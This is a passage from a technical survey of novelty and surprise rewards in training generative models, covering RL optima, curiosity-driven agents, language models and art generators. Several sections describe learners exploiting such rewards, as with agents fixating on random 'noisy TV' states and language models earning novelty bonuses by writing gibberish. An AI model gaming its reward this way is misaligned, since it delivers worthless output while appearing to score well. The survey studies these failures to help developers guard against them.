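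The number of gibberish strings no longer matters either. If every reward is zero or positive and gibberish gets zero, training cannot raise gibberish's total share of outputs above what it is under the copy. Multiplying value by novelty has the same effect, as long as worthless outputs score exactly zero. *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) measures creativity this way, so an output that breaks the rules of its task scores zero however novel it is.

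The gate's effectiveness depends on how accurate its test is. If the test wrongly passes one gibberish string in a million, then of the 10^94 possible strings, 10^88 gibberish strings would still receive the full surprisal bonus, compared with 10^34 sensible lines. A gate therefore works best where a program can check value exactly, as with a mathematical answer, and offers much less protection when the test is another model's opinion.

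### Ordinary training can specify a narrow result

Most reinforcement learning includes no novelty bonus, which corresponds to λ = 0. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, often has a narrow optimum. On this view, mode collapse can be a sign that training has worked. Their argument compares two outputs at the optimum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

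If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero. The copy writes the window poem six times as often as the tax-inspector poem, so a perfectly trained model does too. Loosening the penalty doesn't change this ratio, because β has dropped out of the formula. The same is usually true in mathematics, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1, so training doesn't make a rare correct method more likely relative to a common one.

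Small differences in reward have the opposite effect. Suppose β is 0.001 and a judge gives the window poem 1 and the other two poems 0.99. The window poem's share rises from 60 to 99.997 per cent. If the tax-inspector poem gets the 1 instead, it ends up with 99.96 per cent. With a penalty this weak, an error in the second decimal place of the judge's score could decide which poem the model produces almost every time.

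GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a small simulated problem with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was less likely under the reference. According to the formula, the optimum switches from the likelier answer to the higher-reward one at β = 0.132. When they trained policies at several values of β, the switch came between 0.15 and 0.10.

The formula is less reliable as a forecast for a language model, because real runs stop well short of the optimum. For example, the Olmo models that skipped supervised fine-tuning kept most of their diversity with no KL penalty, although the formula predicts extreme narrowing in that case wherever rewards differ.

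GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. The formula explains the preference for 1 but not why the other answer disappeared, since with equal rewards the optimum keeps the original proportions. The most likely reason is chance, because when both answers earn the same reward and the penalty is weak, almost nothing corrects a random drift towards one of them.

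### Proposed remedies

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the trainer finds the outputs whose reward passes a threshold and picks the one likeliest under the copy as an anchor, z. Every output y above the threshold then receives

$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\big)$$

This amounts to a gated surprisal bonus with λ = β, the setting that gave each of the three rain poems a one-third share. The change to the rewards can be tiny. If the window poem is the anchor and β is 0.001, the tax-inspector poem receives a reward of 1.0018 instead of 1.

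In the test with 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs gave the two answers nearly equally often and still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters on open-ended requests. Ordinary training produced 3.9 distinct kinds of answer, and MARA produced 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the penalty, with a standard error of about 0.25. A reward model not used in training also scored the MARA answers higher. But when diversity was measured with embeddings, the MARA answers were no more diverse than those from ordinary training, and less diverse than the untrained model's.

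The method produced a similar pattern with molecules. In one test, adding MARA to REINVENT, an established way of training molecule generators, yielded 4 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules, but a count of structurally different types fell from 67 to 59. Any bonus based on surprisal has this limit, since small details can make an output rare under the copy even when it closely resembles the others.

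Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the penalty instead. They separately weight the two parts of the KL divergence: the average surprisal of the generator's outputs under the copy (the *cross-entropy*) and the generator's entropy. A developer can then reward variety strongly while pulling the generator only gently towards the copy. If the entropy has weight β and the cross-entropy has weight β − λ, the objective is identical to the one with a surprisal bonus, so the earlier table applies here too. Lowering the cross-entropy weight too far would therefore also let in gibberish.

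### Changing the divergence in the penalty

Another option is to reverse the penalty to D(π0‖π), which might preserve variety because it rises steeply when the generator drops familiar outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then βπ0(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep the proportions they had under the copy.

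The same is true of any smooth f-divergence. At the optimum, f′(r), where r is the density ratio, depends only on the output's reward, so outputs with equal rewards have equal density ratios. No penalty of this kind can raise the probability of the tax-inspector poem relative to an equally good window poem. That requires changing the rewards or weighting entropy separately.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalty's strength and the relative sizes of the rewards affect variety more than the penalty's direction does. That seems right when rewards are equal, but the direction can matter a good deal when they differ slightly. When the window poem scores 1, the other poems score 0.99 and β is 0.001, everything except the window poem keeps a combined share of 3.8 per cent under D(π0‖π), compared with 0.003 per cent under D(π‖π0). Neither result is diverse, but a generator that still writes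 the other poems occasionally can learn to write them more often if the reward changes.

### Varshney's limit on novelty and quality

These optima all depend on a frozen copy, which does not update on the generator's outputs. Another way to measure novelty is *Bayesian surprise*, the KL divergence between an observer's beliefs after and before seeing an output. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013) proposed it as a novelty score for computer-generated recipes, alongside a score for how pleasant each dish should taste.

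Varshney (2017), in *On Data-Driven Creativity*, asks how high the average surprise can be if the average quality has to reach some level Q. An output in this theory is an unordered set of components, as a recipe is a set of ingredients, and all the possible components are known in advance. A fixed function gives each output its quality. The observer knows a collection of earlier works, Θ, and a creative algorithm is any probability distribution P over outputs. The limit is then

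$$S(Q)=\max_{P:\;\mathbb{E}[q(A)]\ge Q}\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(A,\Theta)\big]$$

where A is an output drawn from P, q is its quality and s its Bayesian surprise. Varshney's key step is a lemma equating the average surprise with the *mutual information* between the output and the collection, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. This gives S(Q) the same form as a well-known quantity in communication theory, the most information a channel can carry when there is a limit on the average cost of the signals.

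Raising the required quality Q rules out some algorithms and admits no new ones, so the maximum novelty S(Q) can only fall or stay level. Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, summarize the result by saying that higher quality implies lower novelty on average. They add that any further constraint, such as a safety rule, narrows what is possible.

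The rain example shows how much surprise a quality requirement might remove. Suppose each of the four outputs would leave the observer with a completely different belief. The average surprise then equals the generator's entropy, which is highest, at 1.39, when all four outputs are equally common and average quality is 0.75. Requiring an average quality of 0.75 or less therefore doesn't lower the maximum, but requiring 0.9 lowers it to 1.31. Requiring perfect quality rules out the gibberish and lowers the maximum to 1.10, about a fifth less than 1.39. The generator reaches that maximum by writing the three poems equally often.

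This result differs greatly from always writing the letters because it depends on the observer's prior beliefs already matching what the algorithm tends to produce. Average surprise equals mutual information only under that condition. An observer who expects the same string of letters every time learns nothing from seeing it again, so repetition earns zero. If the observer's beliefs are frozen, each output has a fixed surprise score, and the algorithm does best by repeating the highest-scoring output or, when that output is too poor, by alternating between two outputs.

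The limit also depends on how much the observer has already seen. In the version published as *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), surprise measures how much a new work changes the distribution of known works. If a tenth of the known works are of some type, one more of that type produces a surprise of about 0.03 when there are 10 works and 0.0000045 when there are 1,000. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) rejects Bayesian surprise as a measure of creativity for this reason. A component the observer has never seen causes the opposite problem. If the observer had given it zero probability, the surprise is infinite, so a single meaningless new symbol would score higher than any poem made of familiar words.

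Varshney's theorem sets a ceiling on averages. It does not show that any existing model has reached the ceiling, and a model below it could improve in both novelty and quality. It also allows a single work to be both the best and the most surprising. The theorem does not apply directly to poems, where word order matters.

Schapiro and colleagues looked for a similar trade-off in small language models. They trained the models on a network of concepts joined by labelled links, then asked for a path between two concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. A path counted as more novel if it was longer or used rarer labels. The models' paths became less novel as the instructions required or forbade more labels, and the decline was the same in models with 1 million and 100 million parameters. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models propose original research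 ideas that prove impractical. That explanation goes well beyond the evidence, because the task was artificial and the models were far smaller than those people use for research. None of the models was rewarded for novelty.

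## Surprise rewards in exploring agents and in language models

Researchers first saw surprise rewards draw learners toward noise in *agents*, programs that act in a simulated world such as a maze or a video game. Many of these worlds reward an agent only after a long chain of correct actions. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next even for a perfect player, so an agent that acts at random has almost nothing to learn from.

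In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the agent should also train a predictor of what it will see next, and earn a bonus whenever the prediction is wrong. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it quickly became clear that this idea has a weakness, because the errors never stop in a world with random events. Schmidhuber later gave the example, repeated in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), of an agent watching a television that shows white noise. Every picture is new, and the agent can't learn to predict the next one however long it watches.

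### Two ways to measure an agent's surprise

Suppose an agent in situation s takes action a and ends up in situation s′. The world has some true probability P of that outcome, and the predictor gives it an estimated probability $P_\phi$. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define surprise as the KL divergence between the two, so each observation contributes log P − log $P_\phi$. This is the log density ratio again, with the world in the generator's place and the predictor in the copy's. The agent does not know P, so they tried two substitutes:

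$$r_{\text{surprisal}}=-\log P_{\phi}(s'\mid s,a)$$

$$r_{\text{progress}}=\log P_{\phi_t}(s'\mid s,a)-\log P_{\phi_{t-k}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

The first leaves out log P. The second, *learning progress*, compares the current predictor with the same predictor k updates earlier.

A small example shows how they differ. An agent can open a door that always leads to the same room, or switch on a television that shows one of 30 channels at random. In both places, the predictor starts by treating 30 possible pictures as equally likely. After n visits to either place, it gives a picture that has appeared there m times a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 30). The table shows the average reward on the next visit, with progress measured from the row above.

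| Visits so far | Door, surprisal | Television, surprisal | Door, progress | Television, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 3.40 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.29 | 3.47 | 2.11 | −0.07 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 3.50 | 1.04 | −0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3.42 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The door's surprisal falls towards zero, while the television's stays near 3.4, the entropy of a random choice among 30 channels. It stays there forever, even once the predictor's probabilities are almost exactly right. The missing log P term would have subtracted exactly this entropy on average.

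Achiam and Sastry knew this, but argued that the bonus matters mostly while the predictor is still learning, and that an agent which finds the task's own reward in that time never reaches the noise-seeking stage. They tested five simulated control tasks with rare rewards, on which the median agent without a bonus scored zero. Surprisal did well on all five, whereas learning progress worked on two of the four tasks where they tried it. On one of the other two, in which a car must rock its way up a hill, the predictor learned so fast that the learning-progress bonus dropped to zero too early. But these tasks have no randomness, so there was no noise for an agent rewarded for surprisal to get stuck on.

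### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. One version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The researchers saw no agents seeking out noise in the games, so they built a test for that behaviour.

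The test was a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found it, while agents with a prediction-error bonus usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They report that learning slowed "drastically", and show this in learning curves without a summary number. Some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after much longer training.

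Their explanation matches the example above. Once the predictor is perfect, the average bonus equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent goes where outcomes are most random. Prediction errors can also persist in a world that isn't truly random if the predictor is too small, is badly trained, or lacks information about some hidden part of the situation.

Two months later, members of the same group found a similar problem in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used a version that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random, a common precaution against agents that memorise a route. The agent therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary between two rooms. An agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400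 points, while an agent with no bonus averaged 2,497. This is better evidence of harm than the maze, because the researchers had not designed the game to produce this behaviour.

### Rewarding improvement

Rewarding learning progress was also Schmidhuber's first remedy, and the table shows why it works. The predictor can improve only so much in any one place, so the total reward there is limited, and a television soon stops yielding any. But Burda and colleagues consider such methods computationally expensive and hard to scale in practice.

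*Information gain* takes the same idea further. The agent keeps a probability distribution over many possible models of the world, and its reward is the Bayesian surprise that Varshney applied to creative works, here measured on beliefs about how the world behaves:

$$r=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\Phi\mid h,s,a,s')\,\|\,p(\Phi\mid h)\big)$$

Φ stands for the possible models and h for everything the agent has seen so far. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) define surprise this way in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. An agent that already believes the channels are random learns nothing from seeing another one.

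Keeping a distribution over models slows training. Achiam and Sastry compared their surprisal bonus with VIME, which keeps such a distribution to approximate information gain. Fifteen rounds of training took 6 minutes 21 seconds with VIME and 3 minutes 23 seconds with surprisal. Surprisal reached about the same score on the hardest task, though its results varied more.

Rewards for novelty and curiosity can also fade before an agent has explored properly. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* that this can happen when the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

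### Changing what the agent predicts

A developer can also keep the reward and give the agent a prediction problem that leaves out the noise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* did this by training a network to work out which action the agent had taken from the views before and after it. The features this network learns mostly describe things the agent can affect, and the predictor has to predict only those features, so a flickering screen across the room or moving shadows are left out. But if the agent holds the remote control, its actions affect the screen and the noise comes back. Burda and colleagues used features of this kind in one version of their maze agents, and the television slowed those agents too.

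*Random network distillation* computes a bonus for each screen without predicting what comes next. A network with random, frozen weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on the screens the agent has visited. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. Because the frozen network always gives the same output for the same screen, the second network's target has no randomness, and the remaining error should mostly reflect how few similar screens the agent has seen. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

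Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull, probably because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. It also rarely managed plans that required patience, such as saving two keys for the doors at the end of a level. Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal found in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?* that the method neither measures novelty accurately nor maximises it well, which leaves its success partly unexplained.

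The method can still fail if a television shows enough different pictures. The second network eventually learns 30 channels, but white noise never shows the same picture twice, so the network always receives pictures it has not trained on.

### A memory for surprises

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this case. The agent will keep making errors on noise, so the method bases the agent's bonus on whether it has made similar errors before. A predictor produces an error as a list of numbers, one for each feature it got wrong. The method then assembles the closest match it can from a memory of earlier errors in the same episode. A second network, which trains across episodes, tries to reconstruct the error and the match together. The bonus is the reconstruction error, so a large prediction error of a familiar kind adds little reward.

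In the test, the agent carried the television through a maze with a random layout and could watch it at any time, seeing a new image of random noise at each viewing. Finding a red box earned 1 point. After 4 million steps, averaged over five runs, agents with random network distillation plus the memory scored about 0.9, around 25 per cent more than agents with random network distillation alone. Agents with no bonus scored 0.85. Every other curiosity method Le and colleagues tried did worse than no bonus, and their own method did only slightly better. Since agents without a bonus already found the box most of the time, the experiment tests resistance to distraction more than skill at exploring.

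They suggest that the second network deals with noise by learning to copy its input to its output. But if it learned to copy perfectly, the reward would be zero for every surprise, including useful ones. So the method seems to need a network that copies noise well but new discoveries badly, and nothing in the reward guarantees this.

### Running away from the past

A developer can also drop prediction and reward an agent for behaving differently from how it behaved before. Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Running Away from the Past*, maximise a divergence between the situations an agent visits now and the ones it visited earlier. Let ρ(s) be how often the current policy visits situation s, and μ(s) how often earlier policies did, with recent ones counting more. The KL version of the reward is

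$$r(s)=\log\frac{\rho(s)}{\beta\rho(s)+(1-\beta)\mu(s)}$$

This is close to rewarding a generator for its distance from a frozen copy, with two differences. First, the reference changes over time, so behaviour brings little reward once it is no longer new. Second, the current policy makes up a share β of the mixture in the denominator, so the reward can never exceed log(1/β), which is 2.3 if β is 0.1. A classifier trained to distinguish recent situations from earlier ones provides the ratio.

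The second version uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two situations is the number of steps an agent needs to get from one to the other. KL doesn't account for this distance and treats all unvisited situations as equally different.

Le Tolguenec and colleagues compared the two on simulated robots. Coverage in the table was measured without a task reward. It is the range of positions the robot reached, as a percentage of the best run by any method. The scores come from a separate experiment that also rewarded the task, mainly fast movement, and phased out the novelty bonus by the halfway point. "No bonus" is the same learning algorithm on its own.

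| Robot | Coverage: KL | Coverage: Wasserstein | Coverage: no bonus | Score: KL | Score: Wasserstein | Score: no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.2 | 78.4 | 4.4 | 4,768 | 7,100 | 4,972 |
| HalfCheetah | 29.8 | 40.3 | 18.4 | 13,826 | 12,997 | 12,197 |
| Hopper | 8.6 | 74.4 | 5.8 | 3,636 | 1,036 | 3,875 |
| Humanoid | 30.5 | 90.5 | 57.9 | 5,358 | 5,342 | 5,163 |
| Walker2d | 17.5 | 74.9 | 13.1 | 5,939 | 5,933 | 5,650 |

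Without a task, the KL agent covered less ground on two of the five robots than an agent with no bonus. The ant's situation consists of 113 numbers, many of which describe its joints and the forces on them. It can reach endless new combinations by waving its legs on the spot, and KL rewards these as fully as it would a walk across the floor. As with the television, the agent has found an easy and endless source of novelty, though here no randomness is involved. A text generator can produce novelty just as easily by varying spelling, punctuation and word order.

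With a task reward, the KL agent's scores totalled slightly more than the Wasserstein agent's (33,527 against 32,408). Le Tolguenec and colleagues suggest that the task pushes the agent to move, so the new situations it finds are new places instead of new poses. The gain over no bonus was only about 5 per cent in total, almost all of it from HalfCheetah. The Wasserstein agent did much better on Ant and much worse on Hopper, so measuring the size of differences did not always help with the task either.

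### Curiosity bonuses for language models

A language model can also be treated as an agent whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that nothing random happens after the model acts, because the new situation is just the old text plus one token. All the randomness comes from the model's own choices. It has no outside source of noise, such as a television, but it can create its own by writing unpredictable text. Burda and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can collect rewards without making progress.

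A bonus for *perplexity* shows the problem most clearly. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between. When it is computed from the generator's own probabilities, a poem with about eight plausible choices at each point has a perplexity of 8 and an average surprisal of 2.1. Text picked evenly from 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000 and an average surprisal of 10.8. Further training cannot reduce that surprisal, because the generator already assigns exactly the right probabilities to its own random choices.

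When the reward is surprisal under a frozen copy of the model, the best strategy is to repeat one very rare string. With a perplexity bonus, repetition makes the string predictable and its perplexity falls to 1, so the bonus pushes the model towards noise that keeps changing.

CDE, one of the methods in the survey, adds two bonuses to the usual reward. The first is for response perplexity, and the second grows as several value estimators differ more in their predictions of how well an answer will score. The second bonus should be safer, because once the estimators have been trained on enough gibberish that failed, they should all predict a score near zero for it, and the bonus should disappear.

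Curiosity-driven RLHF, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to the maze agents. A predictor learns to anticipate the language model's next internal state, and the model earns a bonus for the predictor's errors on top of the reward for human approval. The bonus applies only when the model picks a token outside its k most likely choices. This avoids rewarding routine text, but nonsensical tokens remain eligible. The next state follows from the text and the token, so the predictor could in principle learn to predict it every time, but there are far more possible strings than it could ever train on. Nonsense can therefore keep earning the bonus, just as white noise on a television can keep rewarding a maze agent.

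Yang and colleagues warn that methods of this kind, which treat improbable tokens as novel, reward unusual wording as if it were useful exploration. A model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherently. The reward for approval or correctness has to prevent this, and whether it succeeds depends on how heavily it is weighted against the novelty bonus. The survey notes that these weights need careful tuning and that most methods keep them fixed throughout training.

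Two other methods score a whole chain of reasoning instead of single tokens. MERCI estimates how often the model has already produced similar reasoning and gives a smaller bonus for repeats. i-MENTOR adapts random network distillation and gives its bonus only to incorrect answers. This leaves the rewards for correct answers unchanged and encourages the model to try something else after a failure, but gibberish also earns the bonus because it is always incorrect. This risk is greatest when the model gets every answer in a group wrong. If a developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, even a slightly larger bonus for a garbled answer can become a large advantage.

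According to Yang and colleagues, nobody has compared these methods on a shared benchmark, so it is hard to know which explores best or how often they drift into noise. They also doubt that prediction errors and counts capture meaningful novelty in reasoning, since a model can produce many solutions that look different but follow the same approach.

Some developers base rewards on confidence instead of novelty. DACE penalises a model for being certain on hard problems and rewards certainty on easy ones. INTUITOR uses the model's certainty as its only reward, without checking the answers. Yang and colleagues think confidence may be a more natural guide than novelty to whether a trained language model needs to explore further. Used as the only reward, confidence would discourage noise, but a model can also become more certain by giving the same answer every time, so INTUITOR presumably replaces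 the risk of noise with a risk of mode collapse.

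## Image and music generators trained to leave their data

*CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of novelty rewards for image generators on human viewers. It trained a Creative Adversarial Network to make pictures that look like art but belong to no established style. The idea came from the psychologist Colin Martindale, who held that artists keep making art more stimulating because audiences tire of the familiar, but only in small steps because people dislike work that departs too far from what they know.

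### Rewarding confusion about style

The system is a generative adversarial network with an extra task. Its discriminator learned from 75,753 paintings in 25 styles and makes two kinds of estimate: $D_r(x)$, the probability that picture x is a real painting, and $D_c(k\mid x)$, the probability that it belongs to style k. The generator never sees a painting and learns only from these estimates. Apart from a standard substitution in the first term, it minimises

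$$L(x)=-\log D_r(x)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\tfrac1K\log D_c(k\mid x)+\big(1-\tfrac1K\big)\log\big(1-D_c(k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the picture as art. The second is smallest when the discriminator assigns equal probability to all K styles. With 25 styles, the second term is 4.2 when the probabilities are equal and 11.9 when the discriminator assigns a 99 per cent probability to Baroque.

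No picture can score better than 4.2 on ambiguity, so the generator gains nothing by going further once a picture is ambiguous. The penalty for not looking like art has no limit, which makes the art test work almost like a value gate. Once $D_r$ falls below about 1 in 2,200, that penalty outweighs the whole gain from turning the Baroque picture into an ambiguous one. Random static might confuse the style classifier completely, but it would still score badly as long as the discriminator recognised it as static.

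Elgammal and colleagues mixed the results with pictures from an ordinary adversarial network, Abstract Expressionist paintings and paintings from the 2016 Art Basel fair, then showed them all to online workers. Each picture got ten responses. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 5 and come from the second study.

| Pictures | Judged to be by an artist, first study | Judged to be by an artist, second study | Liking | Novelty | Surprise |
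|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Adversarial Network | 53% | 75% | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.13 |
| Ordinary adversarial network | 35% | 65% | 3.23 | 3.08 | 3.21 |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 3.38 | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.95 | 2.69 | 2.36 |

In the famous result, people took the machine's pictures for human work more often than they did the paintings from the art fair. But the researchers had left out paintings from the fair with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which are the best clues that a person made them. The ordinary network did 18 points worse than the machine in the first study, but its images there were much smaller. At equal resolution, the gap was 10 points. The style reward raised novelty ratings by only 0.19, and surprise ratings were slightly lower. Elgammal and colleagues also acknowledge that a system that copied human art perfectly would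 do even better when people were asked whether an artist made the picture.

### Why a picture without a style need not be new

The discriminator has to divide its probability among styles it already knows. An even mixture of old styles and a smear of paint can both spread that probability evenly. A new style that resembled Cubism more than the other 24 styles would count as Cubism and incur a penalty.

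A simplified version of the reward shows how strong this preference for mixtures is. Suppose the classifier is perfect, the bonus is the average of log $D_c$ over the styles, and a KL penalty of equal weight keeps the generator near the paintings. The optimum is then each picture's probability in the data multiplied by the exponential of its bonus, and Bayes' rule turns this into

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(x\mid k)^{1/K}$$

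where p(x | k) is how often style k produces picture x. Take two styles and two pictures. Cubism and the Baroque each produce the first picture once in 100 paintings, while the second turns up 1.99 times in 100 Cubist paintings and 0.01 times in 100 Baroque ones. Both have the same average frequency, but the generator makes the first one seven times as often. A picture that even one style would never produce gets a probability of zero, so the ideal generator is confined to compromises between existing styles.

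Real adversarial training differs from this idealised case. But Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Computation*, also arrive at a product of distributions when they approximate an adversarial objective inspired by Martindale's theory.

Elgammal and colleagues checked that the reward affects what the generator makes. A version that learned to classify styles but had no reward for confusing the classifier produced recognisable hints of portraits and landscapes, which disappeared when the researchers added the reward. But the ordinary network, which was given no information about styles, also produced no recognisable figures, so abstract pictures are not proof of invention.

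Changing the formula for confusion would not remove this problem. *DeSIGN* (2018) applied the reward to the shapes and textures of clothes and replaced the measure of confusion with a broad family of divergences that includes KL. These divergences may differ in how severely they penalise a recognisable style, but they all have the same ideal output because they all compare the classifier's output with a uniform distribution.

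### Style ambiguity in a diffusion model

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Reinforcement learning can treat each step as an action and reward the finished image. Baker (2024), in *Style Ambiguity Loss Using CLIP*, did this with Stable Diffusion 2, an openly available image model. The reward was a weighted sum of two scores, one for style ambiguity and one for how well the image matched its prompt according to CLIP, a network that gives pictures and texts comparable embeddings. (The printed formula has the wrong sign for ambiguity and would reward an obvious style, presumably by mistake.)

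Baker compared three ways of judging style: a discriminator like the one in the Creative Adversarial Network, similarity to style names as measured by CLIP, and distance to clusters of paintings in CLIP's embedding space. Each had one version based on all 27 styles in a collection and another based on 10 of them. AVA and ImageReward in the table are automatic scores trained on human preferences, and ImageReward also depends on the prompt. Liking and novelty are people's ratings from 1 to 5.

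| Judge of style | AVA | ImageReward | Liking | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, 27 styles | 4.96 | −1.26 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
| Style names, 27 styles | 4.99 | −1.59 | 3.38 | 2.92 |
| Clusters, 27 styles | 5.71 | 0.03 | 3.10 | 2.76 |
| Discriminator, 10 styles | 5.12 | −1.55 | 2.60 | 2.73 |
| Style names, 10 styles | 5.44 | 0.91 | 2.94 | 3.03 |
| Clusters, 10 styles | 5.09 | 0.77 | 3.22 | 3.33 |

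Three of the six models, both discriminator versions and the version with 27 style names, produced blurry, abstract patterns whatever the prompt asked for. The versions with 10 style names and with 10 styles' clusters still showed the subjects in their prompts. The CLIP score was meant to keep images matched to the prompt, but Baker added it to the ambiguity score, so a large enough gain in ambiguity could make up for a worse match. Baker does not report how the two scores were weighted.

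People gave the highest average liking to the model with 27 style names, which no longer followed its prompts and had the lowest ImageReward. They reported whether they liked an image, not whether it matched its prompt, so these ratings measure only part of an image's value. They also saw only five images from each model, and none from Stable Diffusion before the extra training. The study can therefore compare the style judges with one another, but it can't show that the reward made the model more creative.

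### Driving images into improbable regions

Some methods ignore style and reward rarity directly. In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, Song and Elgammal (2026) used the image model Kandinsky 2.1 to produce 5,000 embeddings for a subject such as "vehicle". They reduced each embedding from 768 numbers to 50 and fitted a Gaussian, a bell curve in 50 dimensions, to the reduced embeddings. Training then lowers the probability of new images under this Gaussian, and so raises their surprisal. Surprisal under a Gaussian grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so the reward has no upper limit.

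Two safeguards limit how far the images drift from the prompt. One is a loss that keeps each image's embedding close to the prompt's. The other is a language model that can read images, which checks every 25 steps whether the picture still shows the subject. If it doesn't, training stops.

To test the reward alone, Song and Elgammal switched off both safeguards and ran training five times on the subject "alien". People rated the creativity of the images from 0 to 5. The ratings rose to about 4 as the images became less probable, then fell to 0 as training continued. This is direct evidence of collapse into output that people find worthless, though it covers only one subject. It also suggests that a novelty reward can help for a while without a safeguard, if someone stops training in time.

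Artists have used the same approach deliberately. *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (Broad, Berns and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to make generators depart from their training data. Most of these, such as chaining several models together or altering a network's internal signals while it runs, involve no novelty reward. One method that does use such a reward starts with a generator of realistic faces and a frozen copy of its discriminator, then reverses the training objective so that the generator is rewarded more for faces the discriminator rates as fake. The faces became increasingly uncanny, and eventually the generator suffered mode collapse. The reward did not measure the value of the images, so the artist Terence Broad judged that by eye, picking a version from before the collapse and exhibiting its output as *Being Foiled*.

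### Maximising divergence in music

For music, Chemla–Romeu-Santos and Esling (2022), in *Challenges in creative generative models for music*, state the goal in its most general form as choosing the generator that maximises the divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,p)$ from the data's distribution p. They warn that the result could be white noise, and that a generator can also increase its divergence by repeating a few of its training examples. Requiring the generator to cover everything in the data would prevent that repetition, but the generator could still add noise.

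Their main proposal uses a second, broader reference. Let $p_i$ be one collection, such as piano jazz, and let p be a mixture of all the collections in the domain. The generator then maximises

$$\frac{D(\pi\,\|\,p_i)}{D(\pi\,\|\,p)}$$

The generator should move away from piano jazz while remaining recognisably music. Its score is its divergence from piano jazz divided by its divergence from music in general. A generator of folk songs with divergences of 20 and 2 would score 10, while white noise might have divergences of 1,000 and 990 and would score only 1.01. Dividing by the divergence from music in general therefore discourages noise in a way that capping the first divergence would not.

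The ratio has a different weakness. A generator that imitated the whole domain perfectly would make the denominator zero and the ratio infinite, so the formula is maximized by ordinary imitation of a larger collection. A variant that leaves piano jazz out of the mixture is maximized by imitating everything else. Either might be useful to a jazz musician who wants unfamiliar material, but neither rewards music for being new to everyone. The proposal is entirely theoretical, so there is no generated music to rate.

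In *Creative divergent synthesis with generative models*, Chemla–Romeu-Santos and Esling (2022) propose a training objective called Bounded Adversarial Divergence and call their results preliminary. A bound would limit the reward the generator can get by drifting towards white noise but, like any capped novelty reward, would not by itself separate good music from noise.

### Surprising a listener

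Bunescu and Uduehi's *Learning to Surprise* (2019) uses two models, a composer and an audience. The audience model predicts what will come next, and the composer receives these predictions as it composes. Surprise then means departing from the audience model's predictions, whether or not the composer would have predicted the same thing.

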